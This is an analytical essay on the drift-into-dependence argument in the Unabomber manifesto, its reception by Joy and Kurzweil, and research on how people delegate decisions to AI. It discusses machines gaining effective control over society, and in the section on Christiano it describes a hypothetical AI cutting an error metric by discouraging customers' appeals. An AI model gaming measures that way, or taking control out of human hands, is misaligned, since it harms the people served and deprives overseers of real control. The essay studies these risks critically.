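# The Drift-into-Dependence Argument in the 1995 Unabomber Manifesto

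## The passage, its author and how Bill Joy came to quote it

The drift-into-dependence argument concerns what would become of people if machines could do everything better than they can. Kaczynski (1995) set it out in paragraphs 172 to 174 of *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which newspapers called the Unabomber manifesto. He claimed that people would come to depend on machines through many small, sensible steps, until they could no longer refuse what the machines decided. This would not require people to hand over power or machines to seize it. If people did keep control, he added, only a tiny elite would hold it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it from Kurzweil's book in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

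Theodore Kaczynski taught mathematics at the University of California at Berkeley before he left his post and moved to the woods of Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he carried out a bombing campaign, mostly by mail. He killed three people and injured 23, according to the reward notice at the top of *The Unabomber Manifesto* (1995), an online copy of his text. In June 1995 he sent the manifesto to two newspapers, signed FC, for Freedom Club. He threatened to mail another bomb "with intent to kill" unless one of them published it, and offered to stop killing if one did. According to The New York Times' *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (1995), Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI asked for publication, and on 19 September 1995 The Washington Post (1995) printed all 35,000 words as a supplement. Kaczynski's brother read it and grew suspicious. Kaczynski pleaded guilty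 in 1998 and began a life sentence. The murders explain how the manifesto got into print, but they are not evidence for or against its argument about machines, and nothing in its reasoning excuses them.

### What the three paragraphs claim

The passage uses two of the manifesto's terms. "The system" is Kaczynski's name for industrial society as an interlocking whole, which he thought nobody could reform while preserving people's dignity and autonomy. The "power process" is the human need to have goals, work for them and reach at least some of them, a need he supposed was "probably based in biology". He added autonomy as a fourth element but cautioned that not everyone may need it. He illustrated the power process with a man who gets whatever he wants by wishing for it. The man enjoys himself at first, then grows bored and demoralised, and may become clinically depressed.

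Paragraph 172 opens with the supposition that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do all things better than human beings. Machines would then presumably do all the work. People would either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control over them.

Paragraph 173 covers the machine-control branch of the argument, in which the machines make the decisions. Kaczynski writes that nobody can guess how such machines would behave, so the fate of humanity would lie with them. He expects the objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all power. His answer, the part that later readers remember, is that control would pass to the machines by drift, through many separately reasonable steps and without any decision to give it away. As society grows more complex and machines grow more intelligent, people leave more and more decisions to them, "simply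 because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones". In time the decisions that keep the system running may become too complex for human beings to make intelligently. The machines would then have effective control, meaning that they determine what happens, whoever holds the formal authority. People could not switch the machines off, because they would be so dependent on them that doing so "would amount to suicide".

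Paragraph 174 covers the case in which a tiny elite controls the large systems of machines, though an ordinary man may still control his car or his personal computer. Kaczynski thought this was already true in 1995 but expected two differences. The elite would have better techniques for controlling everyone else, and it would no longer need their work, which would make them superfluous. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would feed everyone, see that each person had a wholesome hobby and send the dissatisfied for treatment. Life would then offer nothing to strive for, so someone would have to engineer people, biologically or psychologically, to remove their need for the power process or divert it into something harmless. Kaczynski writes that such people might be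 happy but would not be free, and he compares them to domestic animals.

### From the manifesto to *Wired*

Joy traced his interest to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He and Kurzweil had both spoken at a technology conference, and Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over to continue an argument about whether people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of his book. In a panel discussion printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil recalled that critics had faulted his first book for saying too little about the dangers of technology. He therefore wrote more about the dangers in the new one, and Joy "picked up on the downside scenarios".

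The passage described the scenario that troubled Joy most. Kurzweil had placed it at the start of a section titled "The New Luddite Challenge", with no introduction, and named Kaczynski only at the end, on the next page of the printed book. Joy began handing the book to friends, letting them read the quotation and watching their reactions when they discovered the author. His essay also quotes the whole passage under Kurzweil's heading before naming Kaczynski.

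Joy's version of the passage differs slightly from the manifesto's, in six places. Four of the changes already appear in Kurzweil's book, and the other two appear only in Joy's essay.

| The Washington Post | Kurzweil | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| "all power" | "all the power" | "all the power" |
| "and as machines become" | "and machines become" | "and machines become" |
| "more and more of their decisions" | "more of their decisions" | "more of their decisions" |
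| "turn the machine off" | "turn the machines off" | "turn the machines off" |
| "or to make them" | "or to make them" | "or make them" |
| "they most certainly will not be free" | "they most certainly will not be free" | "they will most certainly not be free" |

Five of the six changes affect only grammar or rhythm. The other, from "more and more of their decisions" to "more of their decisions", affects the argument, because "more and more" describes a process that keeps going, while "more" could mean a single increase. The sense survives because the same sentence still has problems growing "more and more complex" and machines "more and more intelligent", and the next one begins with "Eventually". Readers of *Wired* therefore met the same argument in slightly flatter prose. None of the six changes is as serious as the worst errors Kaczynski described in *The Road to Revolution*. He complained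 there that every earlier printing of the manifesto he knew of contained errors, including omissions serious enough to change the meaning of a paragraph.

Where Kurzweil began and ended the quotation changes how the argument reads. The passage starts with the word "First" because it is only the beginning of the "several possibilities" introduced in paragraph 171 of the manifesto. In paragraph 175 Kaczynski considers what happens if artificial intelligence fails and human work remains necessary. In paragraph 176 he allows for mixtures, such as a world in which machines do everything important and people keep busy by shining each other's shoes. He then concedes that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities", though he could imagine no plausible one that was better. Because the quotation stops at paragraph 174, machine control and elite control appear to be the only possible futures,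 whereas Kaczynski presented them as what could follow if machines surpassed people at everything. The quotation also omits his conclusion in paragraph 179 that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system".

### What Joy did with it

One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He wrote that the attacks were murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. But he also wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument", and he admitted to seeing "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

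Joy then treated the argument as one about unintended consequences. His examples were the overuse of antibiotics, which produced resistant bacteria, and the campaigns against malarial mosquitoes, which led to mosquitoes that DDT no longer killed. He attributed such surprises to complexity, since a change in a system with many interacting parts cascades in ways that are hard to predict.

Joy's cases fit the passage only loosely, because they are failures of foresight. In paragraph 173, society's complexity matters because it puts decisions beyond human competence. Machines take over those decisions and do just what people hoped they would, which is why dependence grows. The antibiotics example could have made this point too, since each prescription may help a patient while the harm comes from overall use, but Joy used it as a lesson about prediction.

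Joy came close to the drift argument several more times. He cited a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries in a free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Joy thought this "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". It does support the claim that people could become superfluous, but Moravec was describing defeat by a superior competitor, and paragraph 173 involves no competition. Joy also flew to Los Angeles to discuss his worries with Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel supercomputers. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was talking about humans merging with robots, but his reassurance closely resembles Kaczynski's prediction. Joy noted that Hillis seemed at peace with the process while he himself was not, but did not pursue the point.

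Joy went on to ask why so few people were worried. Part of his answer was that people had grown used to routine breakthroughs and accepted each new one without question. This recalls paragraph 173, but Joy focused on what he thought was new about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology: their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He did describe a kind of drift when he said that "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" leads to great power and great danger. But he feared that knowledge alone would soon let a lone individual or a small group cause mass destruction, whereas Kaczynski feared in the passage that most people would end up with no power at all.

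Joy's history of the atomic bomb is probably the closest he came to studying how people lose control of a process they run. Work on the bomb continued after Germany's surrender, although the original reason for it was gone. Joy thought momentum was a more likely explanation than the one given at the time by Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, and he drew a warning about arms races from this. His remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that governments and scientists should give up technologies that are too dangerous, and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. If relinquishment kept machines from ever surpassing people, the drift into dependence could not begin. Otherwise, a ban on dangerous products does little to stop the drift, because every product involved is useful and every step is an improvement.

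The first reactions did little to explain the passage. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Kaczynski quotation when Joy's main concern was self-replication. The article itself described the passage in half a sentence.

### Kurzweil's answers

Kurzweil replied to Kaczynski twice. In the book he follows the passage with a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and a defence of automation. He writes that the United States had 12 million jobs in 1870 and 126 million in 1998, and that the share of the civilian population in work rose from about a third to about two thirds. He then asks what happens when employers want skills beyond what any human being can learn, and answers that people will have to merge with their technology. He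 grants Kaczynski "a compelling case for the dangers and damages" of industrialisation but rejects a return to nature, because there is too little nature left and there are too many people. This is an objection to Kaczynski's remedy and does not answer the prediction in paragraph 173.

The drift does come up once, in a dialogue at the end of the chapter. An imagined reader recalls Kurzweil's remarks about all the computers stopping and asks whether humanity hasn't already reached the dependence that Kaczynski describes. Kurzweil answers that we are "certainly there with regard to the dependence", but not yet with regard to the machines' intelligence. This is a large concession, since his own book forecasts that the intelligence will arrive. The conversation then turns to how well Kaczynski writes. Later Kurzweil says that nobody can stop technology from advancing but that people can still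 channel its direction. Kaczynski denied that they can, and Kurzweil gives no argument against him. He might have argued that people who merged with machines might not find the decisions too complex. But he proposed merging as a way to keep up with the demand for skills, and never connected it with who makes the decisions.

Kurzweil's second reply, *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), came in October 2000 and answered Joy. He agreed that self-replicating technologies were dangerous but disputed how much to give up. He thought that renouncing all technology, as Kaczynski wanted, was neither desirable nor feasible, and that renouncing whole fields, as Joy wanted, would drive the work underground. He preferred narrow rules, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also quoted Kaczynski again, on the impossibility of keeping the good parts of technology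 without the bad, and again withheld his name until after the quotation, calling him "one observer". He agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and risks are entangled but disagreed about which are greater.

This second reply does not discuss the drift into dependence, but one remark bears on it. Kurzweil wrote that in a competitive world, giving up technological advancement "would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He meant this as a reason to go on, and he was writing about halting development, while Kaczynski was writing about switching off machines already in use. Even so, both men describe people who have little choice but to accept technology because refusing it would be suicide.

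Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that AI could end human influence over society by replacing people step by step, without any takeover. Jan Kulveit and co-authors named it in January 2025. It rests on the idea that economies, states and cultures tend to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. This tendency, called implicit alignment, would weaken as that need disappeared.

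## The argument laid out in premises

Kaczynski wrote the passage as continuous prose, hedged it with words like "might" and "presumably", and left readers to fill in several steps. The reconstruction below begins one paragraph earlier than Joy's quotation, because Kaczynski makes a supposition in paragraph 171 that applies to everything after it. Brackets give the paragraph where he states each step. "Supplied" marks a step the argument needs but he leaves out.

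Both branches share the opening steps.

1. Industrial society survives the next several decades and comes to run smoothly. (Supposed, 171)
2. Computer scientists build machines that can do all things better than human beings. (Supposed, 172)
3. Where machines do something better, and at no greater cost, they end up doing it. (Supplied)
4. So machines do all the work, and no human effort is necessary. (Stated, 172)
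5. Either the machines make all their own decisions without human oversight, or human beings keep control of them. (Stated, 172)

Suppose the machines make the decisions.

6. Nobody can guess how such machines would behave. (Stated, 173)
7. Anyone whose fate turns on decisions he can neither foresee nor refuse is at the mercy of whoever makes them. (Supplied)
8. So the fate of humanity is at the mercy of the machines. (Stated, 173)

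Someone may object that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all power. Kaczynski answers as follows.

9. As society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, people leave more and more decisions to machines, because the machines get better results. (Stated, 173)
10. The decisions that keep the system running may become too complex for people to make intelligently. (Stated, 173)
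11. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. (Stated, 173)
12. People will not commit suicide to get control back. (Supplied)
13. So machines could gain effective control although nobody handed it over and no machine seized it. (Stated, 173)

Suppose instead that people keep control.

14. A tiny elite controls the large systems of machines, as it does already. (Stated, 174)
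15. The elite has better techniques for controlling everyone else and no longer needs their work. (Stated, 174)
16. Nothing else restrains the elite. (Supplied)
17. So the elite decides whether everyone else is to die, dwindle or live on in its care. (Implied, 174)
18. People living in its care would have no purpose, so someone would have to engineer them to bear it. (Stated, 174, relying on the power process)
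19. So they would not be free. (Stated, 174)

In these paragraphs, Kaczynski draws no joint conclusion from the two branches, but most readers will infer that ordinary people lose control of their fate either way.

The mention of cost in step 3 matters because being better at a job does not guarantee getting it. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still has reason to employ the secretary. *Viewpoint* (2018), a paper on artificial intelligence and labour that starts from Joy's article, argues that intelligent machines will increase the hours people work, but only until machines can replace people entirely and reproduce as cheaply as people do. If that condition is added to Kaczynski's postulate, it does follow that human work will no longer be necessary.

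### Where the drift sits

The drift occupies steps 9 to 13, inside the machine-control branch. Without it, paragraph 173 would amount to the near-truism that if machines decided everything and nobody could predict their decisions, people would be at their mercy. Kaczynski uses the drift to answer the natural objection that people would therefore keep some decisions for themselves.

Kaczynski is confident that people will leave more decisions to machines, and that machines will be in control once the decisions are too complex for people. But he writes only that such a stage "may be reached". This is enough to answer someone who thinks machines could never take control, though it does not show that they are likely to.

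The elite-control branch opens with the words "On the other hand". It describes a world in which the drift has not happened, or has not gone all the way, and some human beings still decide what the machines do. Most people are powerless there because of other people. (Whether the elite could avoid drifting into dependence itself is a separate question.)

Summaries often blur the distinction between control by machines and control by an elite. According to *Viewpoint*, the manifesto's premise is that intelligent machines will lead to the extermination of a vast portion of humanity or its relegation to "pets". In paragraph 174, an elite does both, so this summary omits the case in which machines take control. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, also reports two outcomes: eradication, or a life like that of domesticated animals for everyone except perhaps a small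 elite. But Kaczynski does not predict that machines would eradicate anyone.

In The Technium's *The Unabomber Was Right*, Kevin Kelly quotes the passage on the drift into dependence but omits the other branch, control by an elite. He runs the quotation on into sentences from earlier in the manifesto, where Kaczynski predicts that technology will acquire almost complete control over human behaviour. Those sentences concern drugs, propaganda and other techniques that work on people's minds. No such techniques are needed in paragraph 173, because people accept the machines' decisions for the sake of the results. The newsletter Pessimists Archive lists dependence on machines and control by an elite as separate outcomes.

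Kaczynski's wording may have added to the confusion. In paragraph 172 he writes that the machines might be "permitted" to make their own decisions, which sounds like a grant of power, but in paragraph 173 he denies that anyone would grant it. The paragraphs are consistent if "permitted" can mean merely that people let it happen. But then a society's formal arrangements would not be enough to show which branch it is in. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which reprints the drift passage, also contains a forecast that nations will adopt machines as governments, while the old human governments may survive as ceremonial figureheads, as many monarchies did. People would then keep formal control, but the case would still belong to the machine-control branch, because Kaczynski is asking there who has effective control.

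### How much superiority the drift requires

The passage begins by assuming machines that surpass people at everything, but the drift happens earlier, while the machines are still improving. People can hand over a decision as soon as a machine makes it better than they would, even if the machine is worse than they are at other tasks. Kelly, who found the drift hard to argue against, gave the examples of autopilots that fly aircraft and algorithms that control electrical grids. Machines took over these tasks while people were still better at many others.

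The drift could therefore happen even if the opening postulate were false. Machines would only have to surpass people at the decisions that keep the system running, and people might still have plenty of necessary work to do. The postulate does affect how far the drift can go. If machines do everything better, human judgement would not improve any decision, so there is no obvious place to stop. But if machines do only some things better, people have reason to keep making the remaining decisions, which keeps them in practice.

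Machines would have to be much more capable to make most people superfluous than to make them dependent. An elite that still needed nurses, electricians or soldiers could not regard everyone else as a useless burden. Doubting that machines will ever do all things better than people is therefore a good reason to doubt paragraph 174, but a much weaker reason to doubt paragraph 173.

### Whether there are only two possibilities

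Taken literally, the fork in step 5 leaves out many cases, because machines could make some decisions alone, make others under supervision, and have no part in the rest. The fork comes closer to covering every case if it is about effective control over the decisions that settle people's fate, since people either have that control or they don't. But if people lack it, machines don't necessarily have it either, because it's possible that nobody does.

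Kaczynski's own theory of history points towards this possibility. In paragraph 106 he writes that societies develop through processes "not under rational human control". In paragraph 163 he adds that even the few people with real power will probably have very limited freedom, because the system will regulate their behaviour too. These claims are hard to reconcile with an elite that can choose freely between killing everyone else and feeding them.

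The paragraphs that Joy's quotation omits describe further outcomes. In paragraph 175, Kaczynski supposes that artificial intelligence has failed. Machines still take over the simpler tasks, which leaves a growing surplus of workers at the lower levels of ability. People who have jobs need ever more training and must be ever more reliable and conforming, and their work becomes so specialised that each deals with "one tiny slice of reality". Kaczynski expects the system to use psychological or biological means to make them docile. He qualifies this by adding that society may find competitiveness useful and allow endless competition for prestige and power, though very few people would ever reach the top. This scenario does not affect the fork, which arises only if artificial intelligence succeeds.

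Pessimists Archive objects that the predicted rise in technological unemployment did not come in the 28 years after the manifesto, and that more people had jobs than ever before. This is evidence against Kaczynski's claim that the surplus of workers was already growing, but it is not decisive, because the number of jobs can rise with the population while people without training still struggle to find work. The objection has little bearing on paragraph 172, which concerns machines that nobody had built.

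The mixed case in paragraph 176, in which people shine each other's shoes, concerns work. Kaczynski calls such a life "thoroughly contemptible" and expects people to turn to drugs, crime, cults or hate groups unless someone engineers them to accept it. He does not explain who would control the machines. He also never works through a case of shared control, in which machines make some of the large decisions and people make or check the others, although any society drifting towards dependence would have to pass through this stage.

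In paragraph 177, Kaczynski concedes that his list of possible futures is incomplete, so he relies instead on finding no plausible future more palatable. In support, he says it is overwhelmingly probable that if the system lasts another 40 to 100 years, people will depend more than ever on large organisations, their physical and mental qualities will be engineered to a significant extent, and wild nature will survive only as remnants that scientists manage. Paragraph 178 adds that technology is creating an environment to which people are not adapted, so either engineering or a long and painful process of natural selection will have to change them.

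Kaczynski's failure to imagine a better future is weak evidence that none exists. *Viewpoint* mentions that the writer Peter Frase counted extermination, which he called "exterminism", as only one of four possible futures. Kaczynski's confidence in his forecast in paragraph 177 also conflicts with his principle, in paragraph 103, that nobody can predict the consequences of a change large enough to alter a long-term trend. He calls his principles rules of thumb, but he also asks for "good, solid reasons" before anyone accepts a conclusion that conflicts with them, so his own forecast needs such reasons too.

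### Shared democratic control

In the elite-control branch, Kaczynski concludes that if humans keep control of the machines, a tiny elite will hold that control. The only reason he gives in the passage is that this is already so. The most important case he omits is that a large public could control the machines through elections, courts and laws.

Other parts of the manifesto suggest an answer. In paragraph 117 Kaczynski argues that when a decision affects a million people, each of them has, on average, a one-millionth share in making it. He says that officials, executives and technical specialists usually decide, and that when the public does vote, one vote rarely matters. In a note he dismisses elections decided by one or two votes as rare. In paragraph 119 he adds that technical necessity guides the system, whatever its ideology. In support, he quotes the writer L. Sprague de Camp, who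 observed that bank clerks in Chicago, Tokyo and Moscow live far more like one another than like anyone who lived a thousand years ago. Kaczynski allows that ideology has some effect, but he thinks technology affects how the average man lives far more than political structure does.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that a tiny elite would hold power. A million people with a one-millionth share each control the whole decision together. No single voter can determine the result, but together the voters can remove a government that threatens them, and they are unlikely to choose their own extermination. The argument does show that democracy cannot provide freedom as Kaczynski defines it in paragraph 94, which is control over the life-and-death issues of one's own existence, alone or in a small group. A democracy could fail to provide that freedom and still protect people from everything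 Kaczynski says in paragraph 174 that an elite might do to them.

He has a better reply in paragraph 133, where he argues that no law, institution or custom can protect people permanently, because social arrangements break down and technological advances remain. Democratic control might well decay, but rule by an elite is also a social arrangement, so the principle gives no reason to expect it to last longer. He even concedes, in paragraph 96, that freedom of the press is an important tool for limiting the concentration of political power.

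Brown and Duguid made a related complaint about Joy in *Don't Count Society Out*, arguing that "tunnel vision" makes technological futures look unavoidable because prophets leave out the environment in which people develop and use technology. In *Response to Bill Joy and Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, a version of the same reply, they wrote that technological and social systems shape each other. The complaint fits paragraph 174, where machines change beyond recognition but the distribution of power over them stays as it was in 1995. Their example is that the PalmPilot and the Game Boy beat more complex rivals because people found them easy to use, and then so many people owned one that help was easy to find. This offers only limited support, because influencing which gadgets succeed is very different from governing the machines that run an economy.

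### The step to "dump the whole stinking system"

The scenarios before paragraph 179 cannot by themselves support its one-sentence conclusion. Kaczynski also has to show that collapse would be better than those futures and that no smaller remedy would work.

In paragraph 167, he admits that many people would die if the system broke down suddenly, because the world can no longer feed its population without advanced technology. He replies that the breakdown might come anyway, and would be worse the longer the system had grown. He also argues that the system's survival might not bring less suffering, and that to many people freedom and dignity matter more than a long life or the avoidance of pain.

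The drift argument is hard to reconcile with this remedy. Kaczynski compares turning off the machines to suicide, yet he recommends shutting down the whole system. He can avoid contradiction by insisting that people act before their dependence is complete. But by his own account they already depend on the system for food, so he is asking them to accept mass death now to escape a dependence that might come later. He adds in paragraph 195 that the revolution must be worldwide and that it could end with dictators dominating the system, which he calls "a risk that has to be taken".

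Kaczynski rejects smaller remedies because he thinks nobody can keep the good parts of technology without the bad. His example in paragraph 121 is medicine, which depends on chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and a rich economy. This shows that a society that wants modern medicine must keep much else as well, but not that it must let machines make its decisions. A reader commenting beneath the Pessimists Archive article similarly argues that people could pause AI until safety technology catches up and still make progress on fusion reactors and organ printing.

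Kelly rejects the remedy for two other reasons. He notes that opponents of civilisation offer no picture of a desirable life after the collapse. He also denies that technology reduces freedom, because people all over the world leave mountain shacks much like Kaczynski's for cities, where they have more choices. This migration is good evidence of what people want, and it counts against paragraph 179. But it does almost nothing to weaken the drift argument, since Kaczynski expects people to have good reason to take each step into dependence.

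### Moen's criticism, and what survives it

Moen thinks the manifesto looks empirical but its conclusions depend on ethical premises that Kaczynski neither states nor defends. The main one is a double standard. Kaczynski concedes that disease threatened people before industry, but replies that they could accept the risk stoically, since it was nobody's fault. Moen asks why people today could not be equally stoical about the troubles of industrial life. He argues that if the question is how good people's lives are, it should not matter whether a hardship comes from nature or from technology. Kaczynski worries about power plant failures and oppressive bureaucracies, but not about droughts or oppressive tribes.

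Moen thinks the same double standard explains why Kaczynski counts so few benefits of industrial society. Average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, which Moen credits to technologies such as vaccines, sewers and artificial fertilisers. Kaczynski does not even count the legal freedom to live in the wild in industrial society's favour, because he holds that an opportunity loses its value when society grants it. On these terms, Moen writes, industrial society "simply cannot win". If life inside it has almost no value, people have nothing to lose by destroying it, and a revolution could be worth attempting even if it were unlikely to succeed. Moen therefore concludes that the problem with the argument lies in its ethics.

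Moen also objects that Kaczynski gives no argument for expecting only eradication or a comfortable captivity, and that this expectation is hard to reconcile with his later claim that no society can accurately predict its own behaviour over any considerable time. Moen overlooks the concession in paragraph 177, but the objection does count against Kaczynski's confidence in dismissing every other future. It does not affect paragraph 173, because Kaczynski declines there to guess what the machines would do.

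Without the double standard, the call to dump the system fails, because Kaczynski would have to weigh the lives that technology saves against the freedom it takes away, and he never does. His objection to a future in which a kindly elite looks after everyone still holds in part. Compulsory "treatment" for the dissatisfied is objectionable on most ethical views, but the claim that well-fed people with hobbies are no better off than domestic animals depends on the power process and on Kaczynski's strict idea of freedom. Extermination would be a catastrophe on any ordinary view, so the only dispute there is whether an elite would have the power and the will to carry it out.

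Moen's ethical criticism has little bearing on the drift argument, which does not require Kaczynski to belittle the benefits of technology, because people hand over decisions in order to enjoy those benefits. Moen accepts that two of the manifesto's worries have force. The first is that technology's effects are hard to predict, as nobody could have predicted that the printing press would set off the Reformation. The second is that even accurate predictions might not give people the power to control where technology goes, because a group that holds back loses ground to groups that do not. This second worry strengthens the drift argument, since it gives people a reason to leave decisions to machines even when they can see where the process leads.

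## How decisions pass to machines one at a time

In the drift, people hand over one kind of decision at a time, whenever a machine becomes better at it than they are. After enough of these transfers, machines make a large share of all decisions, though nobody ever looked at that share as a whole and agreed to it. (The political theorist Langdon Winner had already written of "technological drift" in 1977, in *Autonomous Technology*.)

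Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published a comparison of its models' choices of the next step in a research session with the human choices. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, so machines seem to be overtaking people at this kind of decision. It hardly matters who chooses at 51%, but at 64% a researcher who insists on choosing will usually get a worse next step. According to the same article, people still have better judgement about which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end, so on that evidence they have no reason yet to hand over those decisions.

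### An invented office

In this invented example, an office makes 100 kinds of decision, each equally often, and all errors are equally serious. The staff get 10% of decisions wrong, and machines would get 5% wrong. Each year the manager hands ten more kinds to machines, so after *n* years the overall error rate is 10 − 0.5*n* per cent. After seven years, machines decide 70 kinds and the staff decide 30, so the error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%.

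Each transfer gained half a percentage point, and the manager could have defended any of them to the owners. None of them was a decision to give up control of the office. The manager could have drawn up a seven-year plan at the start and asked the owners to approve it, but the process didn't require one.

The example needs two more assumptions to show how the office becomes dependent. The first is that staff who stop making a kind of decision get out of practice, and would get 30% of those decisions wrong if they had to resume making them. The second is that the office would go out of business if its overall error rate rose above 20%.

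| Years | Kinds decided by machines | Error rate | Error rate if the machines stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5% | 12% |
| 3 | 30 | 8.5% | 16% |
| 5 | 50 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 6 | 60 | 7% | 22% |
| 7 | 70 | 6.5% | 24% |

After the sixth transfer, switching the machines off would be fatal. The accounts for the sixth year still look just like those for the first, with a gain of half a point and no loss. The figures in the last column do not appear in the accounts, because the machines keep running.

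Accounting for the risk of losing the machines might not have helped the manager much. A transfer gains half a point in a year when the machines run and loses two points in a year when they don't, so on average it is worthwhile unless the chance of losing them is above one in five. The manager would therefore still approve the early transfers. The calculation is wrong for the sixth transfer, because losing the machines would then close the office. It also leaves out Kaczynski's main worry, that the office can no longer overrule the machines for any reason, even if they never break down.

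The example makes the drift look smoother than it would be. Machines might beat the staff at only 40 kinds of decision, and the transfers would then stop there. A manager might also keep the staff in practice, despite the drawbacks. The example also assumes that somebody can count the errors.

### Better by whose measure?

Kaczynski's one stated reason for delegating decisions to machines is that their decisions bring better results, but he doesn't say who judges the results. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up this problem in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure, but helps less with goals that are hard to measure. For example, he contrasted persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime.

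If the invented office handled insurance claims, it might count an error whenever a customer won an appeal. A machine could then cut the error rate by writing refusals that discouraged people from appealing. The manager would see the rate fall to 5% and hand over the next ten kinds of decision, although the customers were no better off.

On Christiano's account, delegation requires only that the results people measure improve. This condition is easier to meet than Kaczynski's premise, and it leads to a worse outcome, since the people in paragraph 173 lose control but get good decisions. Christiano expected people to notice and replace bad measures for a while, until the task became too hard for them.

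Ordinary chatbot use provides some evidence of this gap. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's.

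Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

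In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to work against the user received a higher share of approving ratings than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues allow that these immediate ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer, in which case they may be accurate. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

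The low overall rates are weak evidence of whether the drift is happening. The study does not count deference as harmful in itself, and its rating scale treats help with technical tasks as harmless, so an engineer who let Claude settle every technical question would score "none". The researchers also say that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering, as with a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is reasonable for a study of whether people act on their own values, but Kaczynski was worried about a whole society losing its skills and becoming unable to do without the machines that replaced them.

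### Whether people defer to better machines

Older experiments suggest that people do not always choose the method that performs better. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster, because they lost confidence faster after a machine's mistake than after a person's. If everyone behaved this way, the manager of the invented office might abandon the first transfer after one embarrassing error.

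However, the same researchers later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that a small say in the outcome can be enough to make people accept a machine's judgement. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Aversion to algorithms therefore seems to slow the drift in some circumstances, mostly after people have seen the machine fail.

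A natural compromise is for people and machines to decide together. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments on such teams. On average, the teams did worse than the better partner working alone. Where people were better than the machine, combining the two tended to help, but where the machine was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Anyone who cared only about results would have a reason to remove the person in those cases, so the drift may not stop at shared control.

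More recent figures show how people use AI at work, though they count tasks rather than decisions. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that Claude performed the task directly in 43% of uses and worked with the user in 57%. Dataconomy, covering a later Anthropic report, said roughly 50% of consumer use was automated, with a significantly higher share among businesses. Businesses also cared more about the AI's ability to do complex tasks than about its cost, which fits well with the motive Kaczynski gave for handing decisions to machines.

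But adoption is uneven. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists in early 2026 for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code on their own. This gap shows that people can use AI widely and still keep the more independent kind out of their work. It does not show that they were refusing better decisions, since many may have doubted that the agents were better or never looked into it.

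### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own AI research and development that come closer than most to tracking delegation over time inside one organisation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figures use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

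Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

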